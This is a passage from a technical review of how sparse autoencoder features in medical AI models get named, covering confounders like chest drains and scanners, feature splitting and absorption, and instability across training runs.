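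Averages also hide large differences between cell types. The best groups from three pathology models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 with the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas. For four kinds of immune cell, including mast cells, the pathology models' correlations averaged only 0.02 to 0.04. With correlations this low, it would be a mistake to name a group "mast cells" just because it was the best match of 3,000.

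Models trained on ordinary photographs did worse overall, but they tracked B cells and T cells about as well as the pathology models. Both are lymphocytes, so this result fits poorly with the earlier finding that lymphocyte features were unique to a model trained on pathology. The two studies used different models and measurements, and neither result settles whether these features are unique to pathology models.

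Gene data have gaps too. The measurements didn't include the main marker genes for fibroblasts, so the benchmark can't check the cell type Le and colleagues had trouble with. A list of marker genes also can't define a cribriform gland, which is an arrangement of cells, not a cell type.

Marker genes can also identify the wrong cells. One published set is meant to identify mesothelial cells, which line the body's cavities, but in these samples it marked ovarian cancer instead. The researchers dropped the mesothelial name, and a pathologist checked the maps of the remaining identities against the stained tissue, so even this reference relied on an expert who could recognise the cells.

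## Names that mistake an accompanying circumstance for the finding

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. A model can therefore seem to recognise collapsed lungs when it is partly recognising drains. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of this in a classifier trained on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so that the researchers could score the classifier separately on pneumothoraces with and without them.

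| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the classifier's overall score mostly reflected its performance on patients who were already being treated. It did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a category contains unlabeled subgroups on which a model performs differently.

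The published figures don't quite fit together. If the researchers compared both groups with the same images of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. With 80% of cases in the drain group, that average would be 0.91, whereas an overall AUC of 0.87 implies a share of about 59%. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) count drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothoraces in the NIH collection's own test set, or 63%. The 80% may therefore be too high, or the test images may have differed, but neither explanation would remove the gap between the groups.

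The gap could have arisen even if the classifier didn't detect drains, because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which may also be easier to see. But the classifier's internal activity carried information about drains. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by this activity, without using the drain labels, 84% of the images in the group with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. An SAE trained on such activity could easily learn a feature for drains. Most of the images that activated it most strongly would show a pneumothorax, so an explainer would probably name it "pneumothorax".

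The risk may be smaller for MedCLIP, the model whose features Renzulli and colleagues named. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's activity and got an AUC of 0.840 for pneumothorax on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. MedCLIP therefore represents more than the drain. But nobody has checked whether the feature that Renzulli and colleagues named "Severe right-sided pneumothorax with significant subcutaneous emphysema" stays active when there is no drain.

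### What else accompanies disease

Many other circumstances accompany disease closely enough to produce a wrong name. The names in this table are invented examples.

| Circumstance | Why it accompanies disease | Possible wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-monitor leads | Staff monitor patients who are seriously ill | Abnormal chest radiograph |
| Patient lying down | Very sick patients can't stand for a radiograph | Heart failure |
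| Portable scanner | Staff bring it to patients who can't leave the ward | Pneumonia |
| Hospital | Specialist centres treat more advanced cases | Advanced cancer |
| Note template | Intensive care units use their own forms | Respiratory failure |

Position is especially awkward because it also changes what the image shows. When a patient is in bed, staff usually take the X-ray from the front, which makes the heart look larger than in a standard image taken from behind.

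Scanners can be just as closely tied to a disease. Pedersen and colleagues also used PadChest, a Spanish collection of radiographs taken in nearly equal numbers on two manufacturers' machines. In their training images, 219 of the 248 pneumothoraces came from the Philips machines. The other manufacturer's images carry an "R" marker in the corner. A feature that responds to the marker would rarely be active on images with a pneumothorax, so an explainer might name it "no pneumothorax".

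Text also contains signs of treatment. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) ranks the words that best predict the labels of chest radiographs. For pleural effusion, "thoracentesis", the removal of fluid with a needle, ranks second, ahead of "effusion". The top ten for pneumothorax include "tube" and "pigtail", a type of drain. Names based on radiologists' reports, or on the similarity between images and medical terms, can reflect the same associations.

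A correct name for one of these features often reveals a flaw in the model. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a model to tell normal chest radiographs from abnormal ones. One of the concepts it relied on most was named "wiring", and its strongest images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The name "abnormal chest radiograph" would have fitted many of the same images but hidden the model's reliance on wires and leads.

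### Comparing a feature with the diagnoses that activate it

Researchers can count how often one thing accompanies another in health records. Antal and colleagues based TRAIL-UKB, their catalogue of features from a model of UK Biobank diagnosis histories, on such counts. The histories contain 5.1 million diagnoses and include only the first occurrence of each diagnosis for each person. The model is a small two-layer network trained to fill in hidden diagnoses from the rest of a person's history and the dates. The researchers trained one SAE on each layer, and 7,712 of the 8,192 features are active at least once.

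As described earlier, gastritis belongs in a reflux feature's name only if it accompanies the feature at a different rate from reflux in general. A feature can also activate on several diagnoses, so the researchers compare the observed share of gastritis with the share expected from all of them. If $a_i$ is the feature's activation on diagnosis event $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 when that person's history includes gastritis and 0 otherwise, the observed share is

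$$\text{observed} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, g_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Strong activations count for more than weak ones. The expected share is

$$\text{expected} = \sum_t \pi_t\, B_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on diagnosis $t$, and $B_t$ is how often gastritis accompanies that diagnosis in the whole collection, whether or not the feature is active.

In an invented example, 80% of a feature's activation falls on acid reflux and 20% on hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Gastritis usually accompanies 30% of reflux diagnoses and 25% of hiatus hernias, so the expected share is

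$$0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.29$$

If 31% of the feature's activation occurs in people with gastritis, that is almost exactly the share expected from how often gastritis accompanies reflux and hiatus hernia, so the right name is "reflux or hiatus hernia". If the observed share is 60%, the feature activates disproportionately in people who also have gastritis, and "reflux or hiatus hernia, especially with gastritis" is better. The word "especially" is needed because 40% of the activation still occurs without gastritis.

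Comparing with the whole population would give the wrong answer. If 10% of everyone in the collection had gastritis, 31% would look like a threefold increase, and an explainer given only these two numbers would probably add gastritis to the name.

Chance also produces small differences. With 100 independent events of equal weight, the observed share would differ from 29% by about 4 percentage points on average even if the feature were unrelated to gastritis, so a share of 31% would not be evidence of a link. For variables with several categories, such as age group or month, Antal and colleagues subtract the difference expected from chance before reporting a result.

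The same reasoning would help with radiographs. If 80% of the images of pneumothorax in a collection show a drain, a feature that responds only to the collapsed lung should have about 80% of its activation on images with drains. So 80% is no reason to mention drains in the feature's name, but 99% would be a good reason.

### A reflux feature that depends on gastritis

One real feature in the catalogue closely resembles the invented example. Reflux accounts for 98.6% of its activation. People with a code for gastritis or duodenitis (inflammation of the first part of the bowel) account for 99.6% of the activation, compared with an expected 31.2%. The feature is active on 31.0% of reflux diagnoses, which suggests that it is active for nearly all reflux patients who have the gastritis or duodenitis code and almost no other reflux patients.

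To test this, Antal and colleagues edited the histories and ran the model again. When they inserted an earlier gastritis code into 128 histories, the feature became active in 98.4% of them. For the deletion test they used another 128 histories, but only 42 of these had an earlier gastritis code to delete, and they left the other 86 unchanged. The feature stayed active in 68.0% of the 128. If that includes all 86 unchanged histories, the feature switched off in 41 of the 42 edited ones. The deletion test therefore supports the name about as strongly as the insertion test.

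The edits show that the model responds to the gastritis code, but not why the two codes occur together in patients. Doctors often diagnose both conditions by looking into the stomach with a camera. The feature may therefore mark people who have had this examination, which the diagnosis codes don't record. "Reflux in a person with a gastritis or duodenitis code" is a safe name because it doesn't include a reason for the codes occurring together.

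### Rules and a language model's confidence

Antal and colleagues built rules to predict when a feature is active, and these rules are another way to check the feature's name. Each rule's score is a correlation between its predictions and the feature's activity in new people, with more weight on strong activations. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the reflux feature, the rule "the diagnosis is reflux and the patient has gastritis" scored 0.988.

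Across the 7,167 features with at least ten activations, the rules' median score was 0.70. Rules that name a single diagnosis worked almost perfectly for 2,037 features. The median was 0.79 for rules that combine a diagnosis with a date, 0.51 for rules that combine two diagnoses, and 0.32 for rules that also specify the diagnoses' order. So rules are least reliable for the features whose names depend most on what accompanies a diagnosis.

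A rule can also correctly predict when a feature is active but miss what makes it stronger. For 17.5% of the single-diagnosis features, the share of activation that occurred alongside another diagnosis differed from the expected share by more than five percentage points. A comparison based on activation strength can detect this difference, which a rule that predicts only "active" or "inactive" can't capture.

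Simple rules could be found without the SAE. Strong values of the model's original dimensions had a median score of 0.75, while random directions scored 0.22. However, those strong values rebuilt only 19% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with more than 99% for the SAE.

The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote a description of each feature from the catalogue's summary statistics and rated how well the evidence supported that description. The model had no access to the rules, so the researchers could compare its ratings with the rules' scores.

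| Language model's rating | Features | Median rule score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 2 | Too few to judge |
| Plausible but uncertain | 2,972 | 0.56 |
| Well supported | 3,982 | 0.77 |
| Highly specific and well supported | 211 | 1.00 |

Features named with higher confidence also had better rules, so the ratings can help researchers decide which names to check first. Antal and colleagues rightly don't treat the ratings as validation. Features that respond to a single code are easy to describe both in words and as a rule, which could explain much of the agreement between confidence and rule quality. The model rated the evidence as weak for only 2 of 7,167 features, so it almost never identified a feature as having no clear meaning.

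### Features for how people keep records

One of the catalogue's features for recording practices has 98.6% of its activation on self-reported illnesses, most of them dated July 1. This looks like a default date for illnesses with no known exact date. The feature switched off every time the researchers moved an active July 1 event to June 15, and it switched on in 90.6% of cases when they moved an inactive event to July 1. Someone who looked only at the months might have named the feature "illness that begins in summer".

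Another feature is active mainly on asthma, with more activation than expected in April and May. Of the asthma diagnoses that didn't activate it, 80.5% did when the researchers changed their date to April, so the date clearly matters. But of the diagnoses that did activate it, 74.2% still did when moved to February. "Spring asthma" would be too narrow a name, and "asthma, more often in spring" fits better. The catalogue doesn't show whether asthma starts more often in spring or people are more likely to see a doctor about it then.

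Recording habits can also influence predictions. Antal and colleagues used the features to identify people with treatment-resistant depression, which they defined by repeated changes of antidepressant. The classifier was modestly accurate, with an AUC of 0.643. The ten features that the researchers selected to explain its score included anxiety, back pain and obesity, as well as one for diagnoses recorded in primary care and another for dates from 1997 to 2005. A doctor might accept the first three as plausible signs of depression that is hard to treat. The other two suggest that the classifier may not work where people keep records differently.

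### Removing scanner features from pathology models

Researchers can remove a feature if they know that it reflects the scanner. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried this with a pathology foundation model and an SAE with 3,840 features. They had 8,141 samples of prostate tissue that a laboratory had scanned on two machines. Because both scans show the same tissue, any consistent difference between them must come from the scanning, not the disease.

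The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a scan's features which machine had made it, and ranked the features by how strongly they pointed to the second machine. They set the top features to zero and, using only scans from the first machine, trained a model on the remaining features to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within five years. They tested the model on scans from both machines and on four sets of images that differed in the part of the prostate sampled, the thickness of the slices or the staining time.

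| AUC for predicting relapse | Original vectors | All SAE features | Without 256 scanner features | Without 3,500 scanner features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the two machines | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Average for the four other sets | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| Very thin slices, one of the four | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |

The gains are small, and on very thin slices the original vectors worked best. The largest improvement on unfamiliar images came from removing 3,500 features, leaving only 340. The removed features are 91% of the dictionary, and they probably don't all represent the scanner. A predictor with fewer inputs is also less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, which alone could explain the gain. Removing the 3,500 features slightly lowered the AUC on the second machine, from 0.694 to 0.691, although the researchers had chosen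 them for removal to make the two machines look more alike.

Removing 3,500 random features would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer inputs. Witte and colleagues tested random removals on a different measure, which compares how strongly the images cluster by relapse and by source. Removing scanner features improved this measure, while removing up to about 1,000 random ones hardly changed it. The ranking therefore finds features related to how the laboratory made the images.

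"Scanner feature" would still be a poor name for many of the features that best separated the machines. These features often responded to the same regions of ordinary tissue in both scans, though some also responded to the empty background. A feature for a certain gland shape could rank highly just because the second machine makes the gland's outline sharper. A more accurate name would be "this gland shape, stronger on the second machine". Removing the feature would also remove information about the tissue.

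### Removing formatting features from clinical text models

Some patterns in clinical notes have more to do with the hospital's software than with the patient. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, looked for such patterns in two language models that predict from a discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They used 49,832 notes about intensive care patients at one Boston hospital.

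The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the models' activity. A language model described each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, and sorted it into a category such as clinical or formatting. They ran this step three times and suppressed a feature only if all three runs classed it as unrelated to mortality and as either a formatting pattern or a trace left by removing names and dates. About half of the features that at least one run had flagged met this standard. The suppressed features included ones for line breaks in lists, semicolons, checkboxes and the placeholders that replace patients' names.

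To suppress these features, the researchers subtracted their contribution from the model's activity $h$ while they trained the later layers:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{j \in A} z_j\, d_j$$

$A$ is the set of artifact features, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. Everything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in $\tilde{h}$, so the method doesn't lose clinical information just because the dictionary is incomplete.

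In the main comparison, suppression raised the AUC in five of eight settings, four of them by a statistically significant amount. In the best of these, the AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.858. The F1 score rose in all eight settings when the model predicted death at a probability above 0.5. But when the researchers chose the best threshold for each model in advance, F1 rose in only six, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Much of the apparent gain in F1 therefore came from probabilities that were better placed relative to the 0.5 threshold. Deleting the visible artifacts from the notes before training sometimes worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.855 in the setting where suppression reached 0.858.

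The study also includes a feature that is named after a disease but probably reflects a recording habit. Feature 6730 pushes the prediction towards death, and a summary of the most influential features lists it as "COPD exacerbation", a sudden worsening of chronic lung disease. A longer table describes the same feature as worsening or new symptoms. Its example passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call a doctor after going home. The table also gives the feature a code for myasthenia gravis, a disease of nerves and muscles. Both codes are for an exacerbation, so the search for codes probably matched that word. A clinician who read only the summary would think the model had found evidence of lung disease.

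The procedure wouldn't have suppressed this feature, because its name sounds clinical. The language model classed 71% to 80% of the features as related to mortality, depending on the SAE, and such a lenient filter can catch only the most obvious artifacts. Mu and Chen recommend that clinicians review the list, partly because some formatting may carry real information about a patient. They also tested the models on older notes with different templates, and the best version with suppression usually did better there too. But those notes came from the same hospital, so it isn't known whether suppression helps where staff write differently.

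### What these comparisons can't remove

A comparison can account only for circumstances someone has recorded. Neither CheXpert nor the NIH collection came with labels for chest drains, so researchers couldn't calculate an expected share of drains from the original data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the cases where medical imaging models fail don't always match the information developers have.

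When a dataset's labels don't record a circumstance such as a chest drain, researchers can train another model to detect it, but that model's mistakes then affect the comparison. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a drain detector for CheXpert with an AUC of 0.84, measured on only 60 images. A detector for the NIH images in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and was right 97.1% of the time. The labels used for that test cover only patients with a pneumothorax, so the result doesn't show how well the detector works on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues used labels from a similar detector, inspected a handful of images and found three on which it had missed a visible drain.

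If a detector misses drains at random, a real dependence on drains looks weaker. Suppose a feature responds only to drains, and 80% of pneumothoraces have one. With perfect labels, the observed share is 100% and the expected share is 80%. If the detector misses a quarter of all drains at random, these become 75% and 60%, and the difference shrinks from 20 points to 15. If it mostly misses small drains and the feature responds mostly to large ones, the difference could grow instead.

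Even perfect labels don't help when two things always occur together. If every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain, as at the imaginary hospital described earlier, the observed and expected shares are both 100%, whatever the feature responds to. The comparison is also unreliable when nearly all of these patients have a drain. If 98% do, the observed share can be at most two points higher than expected, since it can't exceed 100%, and chance or a few wrong labels could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

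Paired images avoid some of these limits. When Witte and colleagues scanned the same tissue twice, they held everything about the patient constant, including things that nobody had recorded. Researchers can do this for a scanner or a stain but not for most treatments. The closest equivalent for drains would be two radiographs of one patient, taken just before and just after a doctor inserts the drain. The lung usually begins to re-expand once the drain is in, so the finding would change too. The most useful pairs would be those in which the lung is still collapsed on the second radiograph, because a feature that is active only on that radiograph must respond to the drain or to something else that appeared with it.

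## One finding spread over many features, and features that change between training runs

Giving each feature one name works best if each finding has one feature. But an SAE may spread a finding over dozens of features, and retraining it may divide the finding differently. A name can then be wrong even if the feature doesn't respond to drains, scanners or anything else that accompanies the finding.

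### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary. One of the three responds to letters and another to digits. A feature for pleural effusion might similarly split into one for the right side and one for the left, and each narrower name can still be accurate.

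Absorption is harder to notice. A specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, and the general feature doesn't activate on them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" if the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

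The invented example below lists which feature activates on each kind of radiograph.

| Radiograph | Undivided | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right effusion | Effusion | Right effusion | Effusion |
| Large left effusion | Effusion | Left effusion | Effusion |
| Small left effusion | Effusion | Left effusion | Small left effusion |

After absorption, the general feature still looks like an effusion feature. Suppose 300 of 1,000 radiographs show an effusion, 60 of them small and on the left, and the feature activates only on the other 240. Every image that activates it shows an effusion, so the name "pleural effusion" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.80. In a test with 50 activating and 50 random non-activating images, about four of the non-activating ones would show an effusion, and the name's accuracy would be about 0.96. Yet a hospital that used the feature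 to monitor effusions would miss all 60 small left ones. To find this gap, researchers would have to collect images of effusions that don't activate the feature and look for what they have in common.

The sparsity penalty makes absorption more likely. Suppose the medical model represents every effusion with one direction, and adds a second, perpendicular direction if the effusion is small and on the left, each with a strength of 1. An SAE could rebuild this activity with two features, one per direction, whose activations add up to 2. It could also use a single feature midway between the two directions, with an activation of 1.41. Both versions rebuild the activity exactly, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.20 for two features and 0.14 for one. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the encoder learns not to activate the general effusion feature on small left effusions.

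### Counting the features behind one finding

*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations*, presented at ICML in 2026, measures how badly a dictionary divides up clinical concepts. Its fragmentation score is the effective number of features that each concept uses. An effective number gives little weight to features that barely contribute. One common formula is

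$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation for the concept. If ten features share effusion equally, the effective number is 10. If one feature has 90% of the activation and nine others divide the rest, it is only 1.2.

The study also introduces a training method, HARP, that reduces fragmentation. HARP takes UMLS terms from the report on each examination and trains the SAE so that the features active on the images match those terms. It matches the examination's features as a whole, without assigning a term to each feature. HARP makes the comparison in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This suits a hierarchy, with a few broad terms near the centre and many narrow ones further out.

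On MIMIC-CXR examinations not used to train the SAE, HARP had a fragmentation score of 22.3, compared with 76.9 for a baseline that tied each feature separately to UMLS in flat space. Reconstruction was about as good. Because the baseline also used UMLS, these figures don't show how much HARP improves on an ordinary SAE. A hyperbolic version that worked feature by feature collapsed and made fragmentation worse, so hyperbolic geometry alone can't explain the improvement.

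Even after the improvement, a typical concept is spread over the equivalent of about 22 equally active features. A low effective number isn't always good, because a single feature that responded to every abnormality would give each finding an effective number of 1. Researchers therefore also need to count how many findings share a feature.

In the intensive care model that Yeo and colleagues studied, features seem to overlap much less. Among the 479 features active more than 1% of the time, only 1.4% of pairs had activations correlated above 0.5. Even so, each feature correlates that strongly with six or seven others on average. Correlation also can't reveal absorption, because the general effusion feature and the one for small left effusions never activate on the same image.

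### Does training on a vocabulary find structure or impose it?

HARP's loss rewards features for lining up with UMLS terms, so lower fragmentation for those terms is partly a result of the training objective. The same concern applies to the prostate features that researchers aligned with pathologists' outlines. Reconstruction stayed about as good, so the medical model's activity is compatible with both the more fragmented dictionary and the less fragmented one, and the choice between them came from the UMLS vocabulary.

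Without further training, the same dictionary was also less fragmented on three other collections, CheXpert, the NIH radiographs and OpenI. Simple classifiers that used its features did better than before on the NIH images and OpenI, and about as well on CheXpert. The features therefore capture more than the habits of the radiologists who wrote the MIMIC reports. But a classifier trained directly on UMLS labels might also work at other hospitals, even if the original model did not represent each term separately.

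A better test would leave some findings out of the training terms. If rib fracture were then spread over fewer features even though HARP had never used the term, the method would probably have uncovered some of the model's own structure. If this happened only for findings used in training, the structure would more likely come from UMLS.

An imposed structure may be acceptable for monitoring effusions, as long as the feature is accurate on new patients. It is less suitable for finding out what else a model has learned, because the training pulls features towards existing medical terms.

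### Learning broad features before narrow ones

The nested Matryoshka design that Bouzid and colleagues used for MAIRA-2 encourages broad features without using a vocabulary. It orders its features and requires the first few to rebuild the activity without help from the rest. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only, the loss is the average error over several sizes:

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

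If the group sizes are 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, the first 128 features must cover as much as they can. If the effusion feature is one of them and the feature for small left effusions comes later, the first group has to reconstruct small left effusions without the later feature. The loss would rise if the effusion feature stayed inactive on those images, so this design discourages absorption between groups, though it does much less to prevent absorption within a group.

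Wesp and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE with four levels for CT and MRI. The design doesn't prevent duplicates, since good names still repeated in MAIRA-2. *Glyph*, published in November 2026, used the four sizes above and trained separate SAEs on abdominal CT scans, the accompanying reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients. The Matryoshka design worked better than a plain TopK SAE on data from another hospital, but that comparison doesn't show whether the early features are clinically broader.

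The three SAEs produced 4,285 features: 3,315 from reports, 627 from laboratory results and 343 from images. The researchers named only the 397 features with a statistically significant link to a later disease. For each one, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 20 patients who strongly activated the feature with 20 who didn't and wrote a one-sentence description. To test the description, a language model used it to sort 40 other patients into those who strongly activated the feature and those who didn't, after being told that exactly half did.

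A name passed if at least 75% of the answers were right. On new patients from the same hospital, 88.6% of the names for report features passed, as did 52.5% of the names for image features, which the model judged from the patients' radiology reports. Guessing can't explain these rates, because a judge that picked 20 patients at random would pass about 0.2% of the time. But the test is easier than clinical use, where nobody knows in advance how many patients have the finding. The rates also cover only features linked to disease.

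Some features that failed still had a recognisable meaning. Radiologists who looked at scans for feature I76 saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports didn't consistently mention. Feature I87 was linked to 96 of the 141 later diseases, more than any other feature, but has only the provisional name "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern". When the researchers covered parts of 15 scans, the feature's activation depended most on the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the bowel.

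The laboratory features illustrate fragmentation. At least 12 of them have names or descriptions that centre on low albumin, a protein in the blood. Two share the name "Low serum albumin", and others add anaemia or a degree of severity. All 12 have numbers below 128, so if the numbers follow the dictionary's order, low albumin is spread over many features even within the broadest group.

Another finding, protein in the urine, has no feature of its own. Its highest values were spread over four of the low-albumin features. Patients with kidney disease may lose protein in their urine, which can also lower the albumin in their blood. A doctor who searched the feature names for urinary protein would find nothing, even though the features contain information about it.

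### Names are easier to find near the input

How many features are easy to name also depends on where in the model researchers look. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs at ten points in a model of patients' health records. Each token in a record is an event, such as a drug or a high troponin result. The table compares results at the input and at layer 6 for a collection of outpatient records.

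| | Layer 0 (input) | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as drugs or laboratory results | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Someone naming a layer-0 feature can often copy the token. The name will be accurate, but a warfarin feature at the input shows only that the record contains warfarin. Layer-6 features take more work to name, but their names reveal more about what the model has combined. For example, in a model trained on intensive care records, one layer-6 feature responds mainly to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol. Doctors use these together to sedate patients on ventilators, so "sedation in intensive care" describes the feature better than the name of any single drug.

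Antal and colleagues found a similar change in their two-layer model of diagnosis histories. Rules that depend on a patient's other diagnoses described 16.0% of the features in the first layer and 33.3% in the second. A study could therefore report more good names by choosing an earlier layer. Readers need to know which layer a study used to interpret its success rate.

### Training the same sparse autoencoder again

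A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same language model and the same data, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other, and counted the feature as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

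For Llama 3 8B, a general language model, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training, and TopK SAEs were less stable than the basic kind. The training loss has many good solutions, and the starting weights influence which one the SAE reaches.

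Features found in several runs had better names on average, but a high detection score doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. One feature, named "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a score of 0.865, but the second SAE had no similar feature.

Results on medical records vary widely. Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21% of features were reproducible across three seeds, and treated their individual features as illustrations. Antal and colleagues also trained three SAEs on one model, matched features by direction and by what activates them, and counted only features with at least 100 activations.

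| Study | Model | Runs | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 2 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 2 | 42% |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Health records | 3 | 21% |
| Antal and colleagues | Diagnosis histories | 3 | 53.0% in at least two runs, 36.8% in all three |

The studies matched features differently, so the table doesn't show which model has the most stable features.

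The 53.0% counts a feature once for each run in which it appears. If one feature appears in all three runs and three others appear in one run each, half of the six appearances belong to a recurring feature, but only one of the four distinct features (25%) recurs. Of the distinct features that Antal and colleagues found, 29.9% recurred. The other 70.1% appeared in only one of the three runs, so a single run could easily have missed any of them. For someone with a list of names from one run, 53.0% is the more useful figure, because it estimates the chance that a feature on the list would reappear in at least one of two further runs.

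Features that are easy to name were also the most stable. Of the features that a single diagnosis describes, 77.2% appeared in at least two runs, compared with 58.3% of those that depend only on which other diagnoses a patient has. The reflux feature that depends on gastritis appeared in all three runs.

Features for rare findings may be the least stable. The Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* reports that common concepts stayed highly stable across SAEs trained with different seeds and data mixtures, while rare, specific ones could change drastically. If medical models behave the same way, a feature for a rare disease may appear only with some seeds.

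### Changing the size of the dictionary

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). To test whether SAEs find such a set, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that lowered the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it mostly repeated something already there.

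In one comparison on the language model GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. These unmatched features tended to lower the error, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

Features in larger dictionaries aren't atomic either. The researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 features, and it often split those features into simpler parts. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with E, among others. These parts resembled the features of smaller dictionaries.

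The same could happen with radiographs. Suppose a model represents three findings (effusion, pneumothorax and pneumonia) and three locations (left, right and both sides). A small dictionary could use six features, one for each finding and each location, so a right effusion would activate two. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, so a right effusion would activate only one. Only the larger dictionary would have a feature that could accurately be named "right-sided pleural effusion". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

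### What to publish with a list of names

A model may still represent a finding whose name is missing from a published list. The SAE may have spread the finding over several features, as with urinary protein, or training with another seed might have produced a feature for it. Antal and colleagues say their dictionary "should not be treated as a unique decomposition".

Unstable features can still be useful if researchers publish the SAE's weights with the names. Anyone can then measure exactly the same features, even if a new training run would never produce them. *Glyph* applied its SAEs unchanged to patients at a community hospital, where 74.3% of the 4,463 links between features and later diseases held up. This is good evidence that the features measure something real about patients, but it doesn't show that another SAE would have learned them.

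Claims about how a model works need more than published weights. A list of feature names should at least state the layer, the dictionary's size and how many training runs each feature appeared in. Antal and colleagues do this for the ten features they used to explain their depression classifier. The feature for dates from 1997 to 2005 appeared in all three runs, but the one for diagnoses recorded in primary care appeared in only one. An auditor who had trained a different SAE might have missed the primary care warning, or found the same information spread over other features.

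### Naming groups of features

Researchers can also name a group of features, as in the prostate study, where glandular patterns could share features. In the invented effusion example, the general feature misses 60 of the 300 effusions. If a group counted as active whenever either the general feature or the one for small left effusions was active, it would cover all 300, and "pleural effusion" would fit it perfectly.

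Grouping features that activate together would fail in this example, because the two features never do. Comparing their directions works better, because the direction for small left effusions points partly towards the general one, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Two features that have similar directions but never activate together are therefore worth checking for absorption.

Direction may be less helpful across different kinds of data. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that a concept has the same direction in images and in text. A group for effusion might then need separate features for the radiograph and the report, matched by patient.

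Grouping features can also make a result easier to interpret. *Glyph* combined five image features for hardened or calcified arteries and found that the group was still linked to later dementia after adjustment for known risk factors, with an odds ratio of 1.41. A group of seven features from the reports had no such link after adjustment. Testing the 12 features separately could have made this difference between images and reports harder to see. Antal and colleagues grouped correlated features because the features' contributions to a classifier's score can cancel out, so a feature may seem important on its own even though its group has little effect.

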